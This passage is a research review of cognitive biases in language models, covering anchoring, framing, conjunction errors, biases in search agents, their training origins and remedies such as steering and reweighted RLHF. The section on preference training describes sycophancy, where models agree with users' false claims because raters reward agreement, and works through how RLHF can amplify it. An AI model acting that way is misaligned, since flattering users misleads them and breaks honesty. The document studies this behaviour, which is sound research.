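Here $n$ is the number of options, $\mu_C$ is the average option chosen under the control prompt, and $\mu_T$ is the average under the treatment prompt, which contains the manipulation. The factor $k$ is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction found in people. For example, if the treatment mentions a low number, people's estimates fall, so $k$ is −1.

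In the dice experiment, the lower sum can serve as the control and the higher sum as the treatment. The scale spans six months, so Jev's score is 0.302/6, or about 0.05. In the original experiment with people, the average sentences were 5.28 and 7.81 months, which gives a score of 0.42. Jev's anchoring was in the same direction as people's but about an eighth as strong.

Positive and negative scores can cancel out. If a change of wording moves a model's answers by +0.3 on half the questions and by −0.3 on the rest, the average is zero even though every answer changed. Kraishan therefore also reports the average size of the scores, ignoring their signs. But chance differences no longer cancel in this average, so even an unbiased model will score somewhat above zero.

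Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, use a different formula. They measure how far each of the two answers is from a reference value, then divide the difference between these distances by the larger distance. If the control answer is one step from the reference and the treatment answer matches it exactly, the score is at its extreme, 1 or −1. On an eleven-option scale, Kraishan's formula gives only 0.1 for the same shift. Scores from studies that use different formulas are therefore not comparable.

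A score from an isolated question also may not hold in a conversation. Weerasekara and colleagues tested eight models, mostly from 2024, and put a neutral message from the user before the question. The average size of the bias rose in seven models, by as much as 0.086 from a starting point of 0.350, and fell by 0.101 in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Familiar questions

In a study published in 2023, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 classic psychological problems and found several human-like errors, including the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem. Later that year, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported that intuitive errors in earlier GPT models had largely disappeared in ChatGPT. They used problems for which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 pence,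 but the right answer is 5 pence, because with a 10 pence ball the bat would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20.

Such problems appear all over the web with their solutions, so a model may answer them correctly from memory. Imperatrice and colleagues tested this by rewriting the problems. Jev solved all three of the rewritten intuition problems every time. It answered the original conjunction problem correctly in all 500 responses, but chose the wrong answer in all 500 responses to a version about a different person. The researchers then wrote thirty more conjunction problems. Jev broke the rule in 54% of its responses, always on nine of the problems and never on eleven others. These results show that success on a famous example is weak evidence that a model applies the rule elsewhere, though they don't prove that Jev had memorised the original.

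Larger general-purpose models seem to break the conjunction rule less often than people do. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments broke the rule, compared with 58.5% of people's.

### Beliefs and preferences

The conjunction problem is about what is likely, and the trend looks different for other classic problems that are about what someone would choose. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta ten questions about beliefs and six about preferences. They asked each model every question 100 times and classed each response as rational, human-like (the usual human error) or neither. The table shows how many questions got mostly rational or mostly human-like responses from the large models.

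| Model | Belief questions answered rationally (of 10) | Preference questions answered like people (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

Within a family, the larger and newer models were more rational about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. On preferences, the larger and newer models were more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 2 to one. Across all families, newer models were significantly more human-like about preferences than older ones, but the difference between large and small models was not statistically significant.

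Bini and colleagues found a similar pattern in a forecasting task. They showed models a chart of a series in which each value is a fixed share of the previous one plus a random shock. If that share is 0.4 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast for the next value is 20. People tend to overestimate how much such a series persists, and might say 35. The smaller models made the same mistake, while the larger ones were close to the best forecast. But the larger models also overestimated persistence when forecasting five steps ahead, where the effect of the latest value has nearly vanished.

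These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the counts describe a trend among older systems. The classification is also open to dispute. *Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between rational belief and rational action, but places base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy under rational action.

### Is risk aversion an error?

The rules of probability determine the right answer to a question about beliefs, but researchers disagree about the right answer to a question about preferences. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a player who can take 100 coins for certain or accept a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth $0.8 \times 200 - 0.2 \times 50 = 150$ coins on average, and Knipper and colleagues count taking the sure 100 as a bias.

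Expected utility theory, the usual norm in economics, requires a player to maximise the average value she places on the possible outcomes, not the average number of coins. A coin can matter more to someone who has few. Suppose she values her total wealth by its logarithm. If she starts with 60 coins, the sure option is worth $\ln 160 \approx 5.08$ to her and the gamble is worth $0.8\ln 260 + 0.2\ln 10 \approx 4.91$, so she should take the sure coins. If she starts with 1,000, the values are about 7.00 and 7.04, so she should gamble.

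Her caution is therefore not an error under the heuristics-and-biases programme's norm for choices, but contradicting herself is. Bini and colleagues reuse a question from Kahneman and Tversky that shows how people can contradict themselves. In the first version, a participant receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, she receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The safe option leaves her with $1,500 in both versions, and the gamble leaves her with either $1,000 or $2,000. Yet most people choose the safe option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

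Bini and colleagues count a response as rational only if the model plays safe both times, whereas the other benchmark penalises caution. They would class a model that gambled both times as "neither", although it would be just as consistent.

On the ecological view, a choice should be judged by how it works out in the chooser's circumstances. A player who can't afford to lose 50 coins is right to avoid the gamble, whatever its average payoff. For a language model, both accounts depend on whose money is at stake. The model has no wealth of its own, and a user who asks for advice may not say how much she could bear to lose. Without that information, neither caution nor a willingness to gamble is a reliable sign of bias. If the model changes its answer when the same outcomes are described differently, that is better evidence of bias, because it doesn't depend on the user's wealth.

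### Does longer reasoning reduce bias?

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive thinking that slower thinking can correct. If this also holds for language models, reasoning models should be less biased.

Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models on eight biases. Psychologists wrote 220 scenarios, which a program turned into thousands of variants, and the models gave about 2.8 million responses. Depending on the model, between 17.8% and 57.3% of responses showed the bias being tested. The researchers conclude that reasoning models resist framing better than other models of the same size but have no comparable advantage on other biases. The table shows the share of responses without the bias for some of these models.

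| Model | Framing | Anchoring | Representativeness | Average of eight biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.2% | 72.3% | 40.1% | 69.4% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 81.8% | 77.6% | 58.7% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Q-32B (reasoning) | 86.5% | 72.8% | 51.5% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.7% | 65.0% | 50.6% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-L-70B (reasoning) | 71.7% | 62.4% | 41.7% | 73.8% |

The results are more mixed than the conclusion. QwQ-32B did better than Qwen2.5-32B on all eight biases, but the reasoning model based on Llama hardly improved, even on framing. The models in each group also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out more steps.

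Kraishan tried to isolate the effect of reasoning on these biases. He took thirty management decisions from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases, and gave them to seven models in 12,350 calls. He compared models with and without reasoning, and varied the limit on reasoning tokens. He could switch reasoning off in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 without changing the rest of the model, but for DeepSeek and Qwen he had to use a separate model for comparison.

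The reasoning models were slightly more biased in all four families, by 0.031 on average, but the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074). The average size of the bias was roughly 0.25 to 0.3, so any reduction on these thirty questions was probably very small.

Raising the limit on reasoning tokens didn't reduce the bias either, but this part of the experiment tested a narrower range of reasoning than its limits of up to 8,192 tokens suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 tokens on average at the highest limit, GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models often exceeded theirs. Only the Claude runs properly tested the effect of more reasoning, and Claude's bias stayed level from no reasoning to several hundred tokens. We can't tell from this result what tens of thousands of tokens would do.

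### Anchoring and framing

Kraishan's scores differed much more between biases than between models. In the table, the effect size is the average score divided by the spread of scores across all combinations of model, token limit and question. The p-value is corrected for testing six biases at once.

| Bias in people | Average score | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: estimates move towards a number just mentioned | +0.163 | +1.89 | 0.037 |
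| Framing: choices depend on whether outcomes appear as gains or losses | −0.336 | −2.35 | 0.010 |
| Escalation: people stick with a failing plan they have committed to | −0.070 | −0.68 | 0.197 |
| Confirmation: people favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | −0.65 | 0.227 |
| Loss aversion: losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.88 | 0.256 |
| Availability: what comes to mind easily seems more likely | −0.035 | −0.42 | 0.256 |

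Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in people, and it did so in all seven models. The framing effect was reliably reversed. Rewording the question moved the models' answers by about a third of the scale in the opposite direction from people's. Knipper and colleagues' score could not have detected this reversal, because it counts only human-like answers as biased and so does not distinguish a reversed bias from no bias.

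The other rows are weakly supported because each bias was tested with only five questions. More calls would make the results for those questions more precise, but wouldn't show how models respond to other questions. With five questions, an average has to be about 1.24 times the standard deviation between questions to be statistically significant, even before the correction for multiple tests. With twenty questions, 0.47 times would be enough. Loss aversion has the largest average in the table but fails the test because its results varied widely between the five questions. Its reversal may also not be an error, since, as Kraishan notes, a decision-maker who maximised the average payoff would show it too.

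Kraishan argues that chance in the selection of questions would not have made four biases point the same way in all seven models. But every model answered the same questions, so an oddity in one question could have shifted all seven in the same direction. Other results suggest that the direction of the framing effect depends heavily on the question. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), a study of how models look for security flaws in software, framing shifted every model in the expected direction. Imperatrice and colleagues found both directions in one model, Jev. When they described outcomes as losses instead of gains, Jev gave the risky option 34 percentage points more probability in the classic problem and 11 points less in a rewritten one. Its choices hardly changed. In the classic problem, it chose the safe option 100% of the time with gains and 97% with losses, compared with 72%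 and 22% for people.

Anchoring isn't universal either. In the study of security flaws, GPT's answers moved away from the anchor. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports large differences between companies' models when a prompt suggests how many errors the model should find. When the suggested number was too low, an index of sensitivity to it was 1.93 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for the older GPT-4o, so newer models are not always less sensitive. The index was no more than 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

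Unlike a random number, a number that a user supplies can also be useful information. An editor who asks an assistant to find the four mistakes in a text may already have counted them. To separate informative numbers from random ones, Jhang presents the same number once as the output of a random generator and once as a figure from a reliable source. A model that adjusts its estimate only in the second case may be responding sensibly, and the ecological account would not count this as a bias.

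### Judgments that nobody can check

Reasoning models have improved greatly at the kinds of tasks their training rewarded, such as mathematics and programming, where a model can often check its own work. If it tries 10 pence for the ball, the prices add up to £1.20, so it can see that something is wrong. But nothing in the shoplifting case contradicts a sentence of 6.55 months, so a model could write a long and sensible list of the facts that favour a harsher or milder sentence without correcting for the dice.

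This would explain why extra reasoning did so little in Kraishan's experiment, and it fits the difference Bini and colleagues found between beliefs and preferences. It may also explain why Knipper and colleagues saw gains on framing. One of their examples asks the model to choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and another with an 83% success rate. The model can find the better surgeon by subtraction, because an 11% mortality rate means that 89% survive. When the two versions of a framing problem describe identical outcomes, there is no better option to calculate. The model has to give the same answer to both versions, although it normally sees only one.

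The evidence on anchoring is mixed, in a way that fits this explanation. Jhang cites a study by Huang and colleagues that found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models. Many of the questions in that study had factual answers, which a capable model may know or be able to work out. Takenami and colleagues also found less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations, which is harder to explain this way. Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or told them to ignore the anchoring number. Jhang concluded from tests of models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 that near-perfect arithmetic doesn't make a model immune to bias from context.

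### Biases in models that search

Many of the tests so far gave a model all the information at once. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models, most of them from 2026, a search tool to find the information themselves. They generated 1,000 small collections of documents about fictional people, so that the models could not know the answers from training.

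Xiao and Yu tested anchoring by changing only the order of two documents on the first page of results, one supporting the right answer and the other a wrong answer. A third document on the page supported neither. In a second test, they filled the model's history with ten steps of a failed search and measured how often it changed its approach, compared with a neutral history of the same length. In a third test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The table shows the harm in percentage points for four of the models. Differences of a few points may be due to chance.

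| Model | More wrong answers when the wrong document came first | Fewer changes of approach after a failed search | Fewer right answers after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |

The order of the search results had a large effect, but nine of the ten models showed no detectable effect of order when they received all the evidence in full at the start. The search test was harder, however, because it allowed only three actions, enough to run one search and open two documents. If the two documents disagree, the model may have no way to tell which is right, and it would do best to abstain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to choose in 67% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 8%. Part of the anchoring therefore looks like the same habit of guessing that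 produces invented facts. Preferring the first result may be a good strategy with ordinary search engines, which put the most relevant pages at the top, but in this test the order carried no information.

The models also went wrong at different points. When the wrong answer was listed first, Claude Opus 5 gave it in none of the 58 trials in which it opened the document containing the right answer, but in 43% of the trials in which it didn't open that document. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the document and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those trials.

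The failed searches resemble the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a project because they have already invested in it. Psychologists have linked this effect to people feeling responsible for the original decision. Xiao and Yu described the same failed steps either as the model's own work or as someone else's, and found no detectable difference. The models seem to stay on the same path because of what is in the history, regardless of who produced it.

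The effect of the wrong suggestion varied the most between models. GPT-5.6 Sol was 41 percentage points less likely to find documents that contradicted the user when it was given the suggestion, so its searches themselves had become one-sided. The three larger Claude models in this test lost no accuracy with the same documents and the same number of actions, so the task alone can't explain the GPT models' errors.

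## At what stage of training do biases enter, and what has removed them?

In the search tests, a user's wrong suggestion misled the GPT models but not the larger Claude models, so the cause must lie partly in how their developers made them. A bias could enter during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, or during post-training, when it learns to follow instructions and satisfy raters. Developers want to know which, because redoing post-training costs much less than redoing pretraining. Outsiders can't retrain these models, so most research on the question uses smaller ones that anyone can download.

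Early evidence pointed to instruction tuning, the part of post-training that trains a model on written instructions and good responses. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested models from the GPT-3, Mistral and T5 families for three human biases. One was belief bias, in which people judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion instead of whether the conclusion follows. They found stronger biases in instruction-tuned models, such as Flan-T5 and GPT-4.

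### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), three of the same researchers, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, tested whether the instruction data cause the biases. They used two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instruction data, Tulu-2 and Flan. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, which contains conversations with an assistant. T5's developers had tuned it on Flan, which contains more than a thousand kinds of language task with single answers. The two tuned models had opposite biases on some questions.

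Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each data set, a method called cross-tuning. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which change the order of the examples and some starting values. They then measured 32 biases in all twelve models by comparing answers with and without a manipulation. Thirty of the biases came from a collection by Malberg and colleagues, which tests each bias in 200 management situations with five variants apiece.

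A bias that comes from the instruction data should reappear when a different base model is trained on the same data, while one that comes from pretraining should remain when the same base model is trained on different instruction data. The table shows scores for three biases, averaged over the three seeds. Positive scores mean a shift in the same direction as in people.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
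|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias on valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Models with the same base model show similar framing and belief bias, while models with the same instruction data show similar loss aversion. The researchers compared models on all 32 biases together by treating each model's scores as the coordinates of a point and measuring the distances between points. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. The average was 1.24 for models with the same instruction data and 1.28 for models with different instruction data. Only the grouping by base model was clearly better than chance. When the researchers used separate scores for each situation, the grouping by instruction data also beat chance, but the grouping by base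 model was still tighter.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. In their experiments, the base model mattered more than the instruction data, but it explains only a small part of the differences in bias between models. Two models with the same base still differed almost nine tenths as much as two with different bases. Some of that difference comes from chance variation between training runs. OLMo trained on Tulu-2 had a status-quo bias of −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 in its three runs, so someone who trained only one model could have got the direction of the bias wrong.

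The experiment may also have underestimated the effect of the instruction data. To save computing time, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The original, fully trained Flan-T5 scored 0.44 for framing, 0.86 for status-quo bias and 0.90 for in-group bias (favouring one's own group). The lightly trained versions averaged 0.11, 0.19 and 0.19. More thorough instruction tuning probably produces much stronger biases.

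A second comparison partly answers this objection, using six versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other groups had fully tuned. These also grouped by base model. But their instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and ShareGPT, both consist largely of chatbot conversations, so differences between them could have had less effect. Neither comparison can show which features of a base model matter, since OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text. All four base models are small and date from 2024 or earlier.

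### Does tuning create a bias or reveal it?

Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which becomes visible only after tuning. This would reconcile the first study's finding that instruction tuning strengthens biases with the second's finding that biases come from pretraining. On the certainty effect and two kinds of belief bias, OLMo and T5 scored between −0.03 and 0.09 before tuning and between −0.32 and 0.53 afterwards.

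A simpler explanation for the low bias scores may be that the models were close to guessing. Before tuning, OLMo got 28.6% of the MMLU exam questions right and T5 got 23.0%, while random guessing among the four options would get 25%. A model that answers almost at random can't shift its answers consistently in one direction, whatever it learned from its training text. A bias score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a base model has no bias.

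Post-training can also change the direction of a bias. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%. Their score is

$$\text{skew} = p_{\text{success}} - (100 - p_{\text{failure}}),$$

and they call a positive score optimism. But the formula just adds the two probabilities and subtracts 100. A model that gives success 70% and failure 50% scores +20, and so does a model that gives success 50% and failure 70%. The score is better understood as a measure of inconsistency than of optimism.

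With that correction, their comparison of eleven base models with the chat versions made from them still shows the effect of post-training. Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, so its average inconsistency disappeared, while Llama-3.2-3B went from −6.4 to +18.7. Each pair shared the same architecture and pretraining, so the changes must come from post-training.

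Cross-tuning measured the effect of swapping one set of instructions for another, whereas Cho and Koshiyama measured the effect of a company's whole post-training, including training on preferences. The base model seems to influence which biases a lightly tuned model has, but full post-training can add to, cancel or reverse them.

### How raters teach a model to agree

Preference training can also create errors through its scoring rule. The best-studied example is sycophancy, where a model agrees with users when it should correct them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task. They also found, in the human preferences used for training, that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over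 a correct one.

Preference training usually has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, which gives each response a score $r$, so that the difference between two scores predicts which response raters will prefer:

$$P(\text{raters prefer 1 to 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably raters pick the higher-scoring response. Suppose users state a false belief, and in 60% of comparisons raters prefer the response that agrees with it. With $\beta = 1$, the reward model learns to score the agreeing response higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.

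In the second step, developers train the language model to earn high scores. A model trained only for this would agree every time, even though raters preferred agreement only 60% of the time. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. If $\lambda$ is the weight of this penalty, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the model's original odds of agreeing by $1.5^{1/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a model that agreed half the time before training should agree about 98% of the time afterwards.

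This explains how a mild preference could become a strong habit, but it doesn't prove that it did. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence was observational and didn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the two-step method above.)

Sycophancy is an error if the model's answers are judged by whether they are true, but not if the standard is the raters' approval. An ecological account would describe the model as well adapted to a training environment in which people scored its answers.

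Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much raters reward agreement in three public preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful response. In Chatbot Arena, users of a public website voted. Community Alignment uses raters from five countries to try to capture a range of values. A language model graded how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

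| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think these results weaken the claim that raters generally teach models to flatter. The gaps are small, and many are largest where agreement is appropriate, since a good answer to a true claim usually confirms it. But they acknowledge that a model trained on such preferences could learn simply to agree. Image classifiers can make a similar error, learning to rely on grass to identify cows when most cows in the training images stand on it.

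A small gap also doesn't guarantee a small effect. When the two responses in HH-RLHF differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time, about the same as in the example above. Some of that preference must be for other qualities, such as accuracy, so 59% overstates how much raters care about agreement.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can fix sycophancy, because a rater who only says which response is better can't convey why. More data of the same kind probably wouldn't help, but different preference data might. Raters in the Community Alignment dataset slightly preferred responses that agreed less with invalid moral claims, while Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred those that agreed more. The two datasets also contain different questions and responses, so the difference may not be entirely due to the raters.

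Developers now often use a language model as the rater, and its instructions can lead it to reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with judges that emphasised or suppressed one of these values. Emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that a judge's instructions can cause sycophancy, but not that they usually do.

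Placing a profile of the user directly before the question had the largest effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models without any additional training. These differences are small enough for grading errors to matter, since the grader disagreed with a majority of human labellers on about 8% of a test sample. Still, they suggest that a model's sycophancy depends on what a company puts in its input as well as on its training.

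### Warnings and changes to activations

The easiest remedy is to warn the model in the prompt. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried this on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B for four families of bias. They also tried activation steering, which changes the numbers a network's layers compute as it processes an input. They could steer only Llama and Qwen, because steering requires access to the model's internals.

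To find out what to change, they gave a model many pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair described a mental shortcut as reliable, and the other described it as unreliable. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction $v$. While the model answers a question, the researchers replace the activations $h$ in one layer with

$$h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The second column of the table shows the effect of a warning in percentage points, where positive numbers are improvements. For the last family it measures how little the model's choice depends on position, and for the others it measures accuracy. The last column shows how much Qwen's average performance on 25 unrelated benchmarks fell.

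| Family | Effect of a warning | Bias removed by steering | Qwen's loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment, such as anchoring | −4.4 | 27.9% | 19.0 points |
| Information processing, such as the order of two products | −1.1 | 28.4% | 10.8 points |
| Social, such as stereotypes | +5.9 | 29.7% | 0.3 points |
| Response, such as choosing the first option listed | +40.5 | 26.0% | 1.1 points |

Warnings greatly reduced the tendency to choose the first option but made judgment biases slightly worse. A model can ignore the order of the options and still compare their content. But when it is told to ignore an anchoring number, it has no unanchored estimate to correct toward, so it may correct too little, too much or in the wrong direction.

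Other studies also found that prompts only partly help. When Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 about optimism and told it to compensate, its skew fell by only about a third.

Steering seems to work on all four families of bias, but Huang and colleagues' control experiments cast doubt on whether it removes specific biases. Random directions reduced bias almost as much as learned ones, which were ahead by only 1.6%. A direction found for one family also worked about as well on the others. If steering removed a particular bias, the choice of direction should matter much more. Perhaps any large enough disturbance changes some answers, including biased ones. That would also explain why Qwen lost so much ability when judgment biases required a strong change. Llama lost less than one point, so the damage isn't inevitable.

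Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so at best they suppress the bias. It should return as soon as the developers drop the warning or stop steering.

### Correcting for biased raters

If the preferences used in training are biased, developers can give less weight to the ones they suspect. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this through $\beta$, which normally has one value for all preferences. A language model acting as judge estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced a preference, and that preference then gets its own value,

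$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}.$$

$\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which the weight drops to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it drops. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a preference with $D = 0.2$ gets a weight of about 0.95, and one with $D = 0.8$ gets about 0.05. Suppose three out of four raters choose the biased answer, and the judge correctly gives their preferences $D = 0.8$ and the fourth rater's $D = 0.2$. The three biased preferences then have a combined weight of about 0.15, compared with 0.95 for the unbiased one, so the reward model learns to favour the unbiased answer.

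Horter and colleagues tested the method with simulated raters. They took questions on 29 biases from the Malberg collection. For each question, they paired the least biased option with the most biased one, and they marked the biased option as preferred three times in four. They then trained Mistral-7B on these preferences and tested it on questions it hadn't seen.

| Training | Unbiased answers |
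|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| All preferences weighted equally | 1.8% |
| Suspect preferences weighted less | 67.6% |

The middle row clearly shows amplification. Raters favoured the biased answer 75% of the time, and the model trained on their preferences almost never gave the unbiased one. When the simulated raters split evenly, the model gave the unbiased answer 47.9% of the time with equal weighting and 82.7% with the new method. Lowering $\beta$ by the same amount for every preference didn't help, because the biased preferences were still in the majority.

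The method depends on how well the judge recognises a bias. The new weights gained over 80 points compared with equal weighting on the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but at most one point on the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. Finding out where the judge had the two answers the wrong way round also required 20 labelled examples of each bias. A bias that the judge shares with the raters would therefore remain, and models often share errors.

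It's less clear that the trained model had lost its biases in general. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, and many of them have no objectively correct answer. Horter and colleagues counted the option with the lowest bias score as correct, so the model may have learned to recognise such options. In their one test of transfer, they trained a model on a different set of 205 questions and tested it on 100 anchoring questions from the Malberg collection. It gave unbiased answers 44.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. This is some evidence of a more general change, but the gain is much smaller than on questions in the same format as the training questions.

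### Learning from a Bayesian model

Developers can also train a model on the answers of an ideal learner, if they can calculate those answers. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried this on a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, and the user then reveals which one they wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the assistant has to infer from the user's choices how much each matters to them.

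There are 624 possible users, so a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It first treats them all as equally likely, then rules out those who would not have made the observed choice. If 200 remain after the first round, each has a probability of 1/200, and the program recommends the flight that is best on average for those 200. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The remaining 19% is irreducible error, because five choices don't fully reveal a person's preferences.

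Language models improved little, if at all, over repeated rounds of recommending flights to users. Gemma 2 9B was right 37% of the time after both one round and five, when guessing would get 33%. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and people went from 39% to 47%. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, Google Research's summary of the research, explains that models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. This error is systematic because it always fails users who would pay more for a shorter trip. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the conversation to 30 rounds produced a meaningful improvement.

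Qiu and colleagues then trained two versions of each of three small models. One version learned from conversations in which an all-knowing assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. The other learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

| | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian answers |
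|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Models trained on the Bayesian program's guesses learned more than models trained on the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues had expected this, because imitating the guesses should train a model to remain uncertain until it has evidence. Noise in the training data may also play a part. In the first round, nothing in the conversation reveals what the user wants, so the correct answer is partly random to the model, whereas the Bayesian guess depends only on what the model can see. With unlimited examples, this randomness should average out, and training on the correct answers should produce nearly the same strategy. With a limited number, training on the guesses should give more consistent results, and the results did vary less between repeated training runs.

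Qiu and colleagues report that models trained only on flights also got better at recommending hotels and at choosing real products in a web shop. The web shop is too complex for an exact Bayesian program, so developers could not have trained the models on ideal answers there. This transfer is better evidence that training removed an error than a higher score on more flights would be.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Qiu and colleagues' models had learned to track a user's preferences or only to imitate the Bayesian program's choices. The version of Gemma trained on Bayesian answers matched the program's recommendations 84% of the time, and the version trained on correct answers matched them 69% of the time. When the first version disagreed with the program, it gave the program's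 second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. A model that had only memorised typical answers would be less likely to favour the program's second choice when it disagreed.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also used a linear formula to estimate, from the activations in the models' middle layers, what the program would believe about the user at that point in the interaction. The estimates were more accurate for the version trained on Bayesian answers. When the researchers transplanted that version's internal beliefs into the other version, its recommendations moved part of the way toward the program's. Changing the beliefs directly also had only a partial effect on the recommendations, and no single layer or word accounted for it. The training therefore seems to have changed how the model uses evidence, at least for flights.

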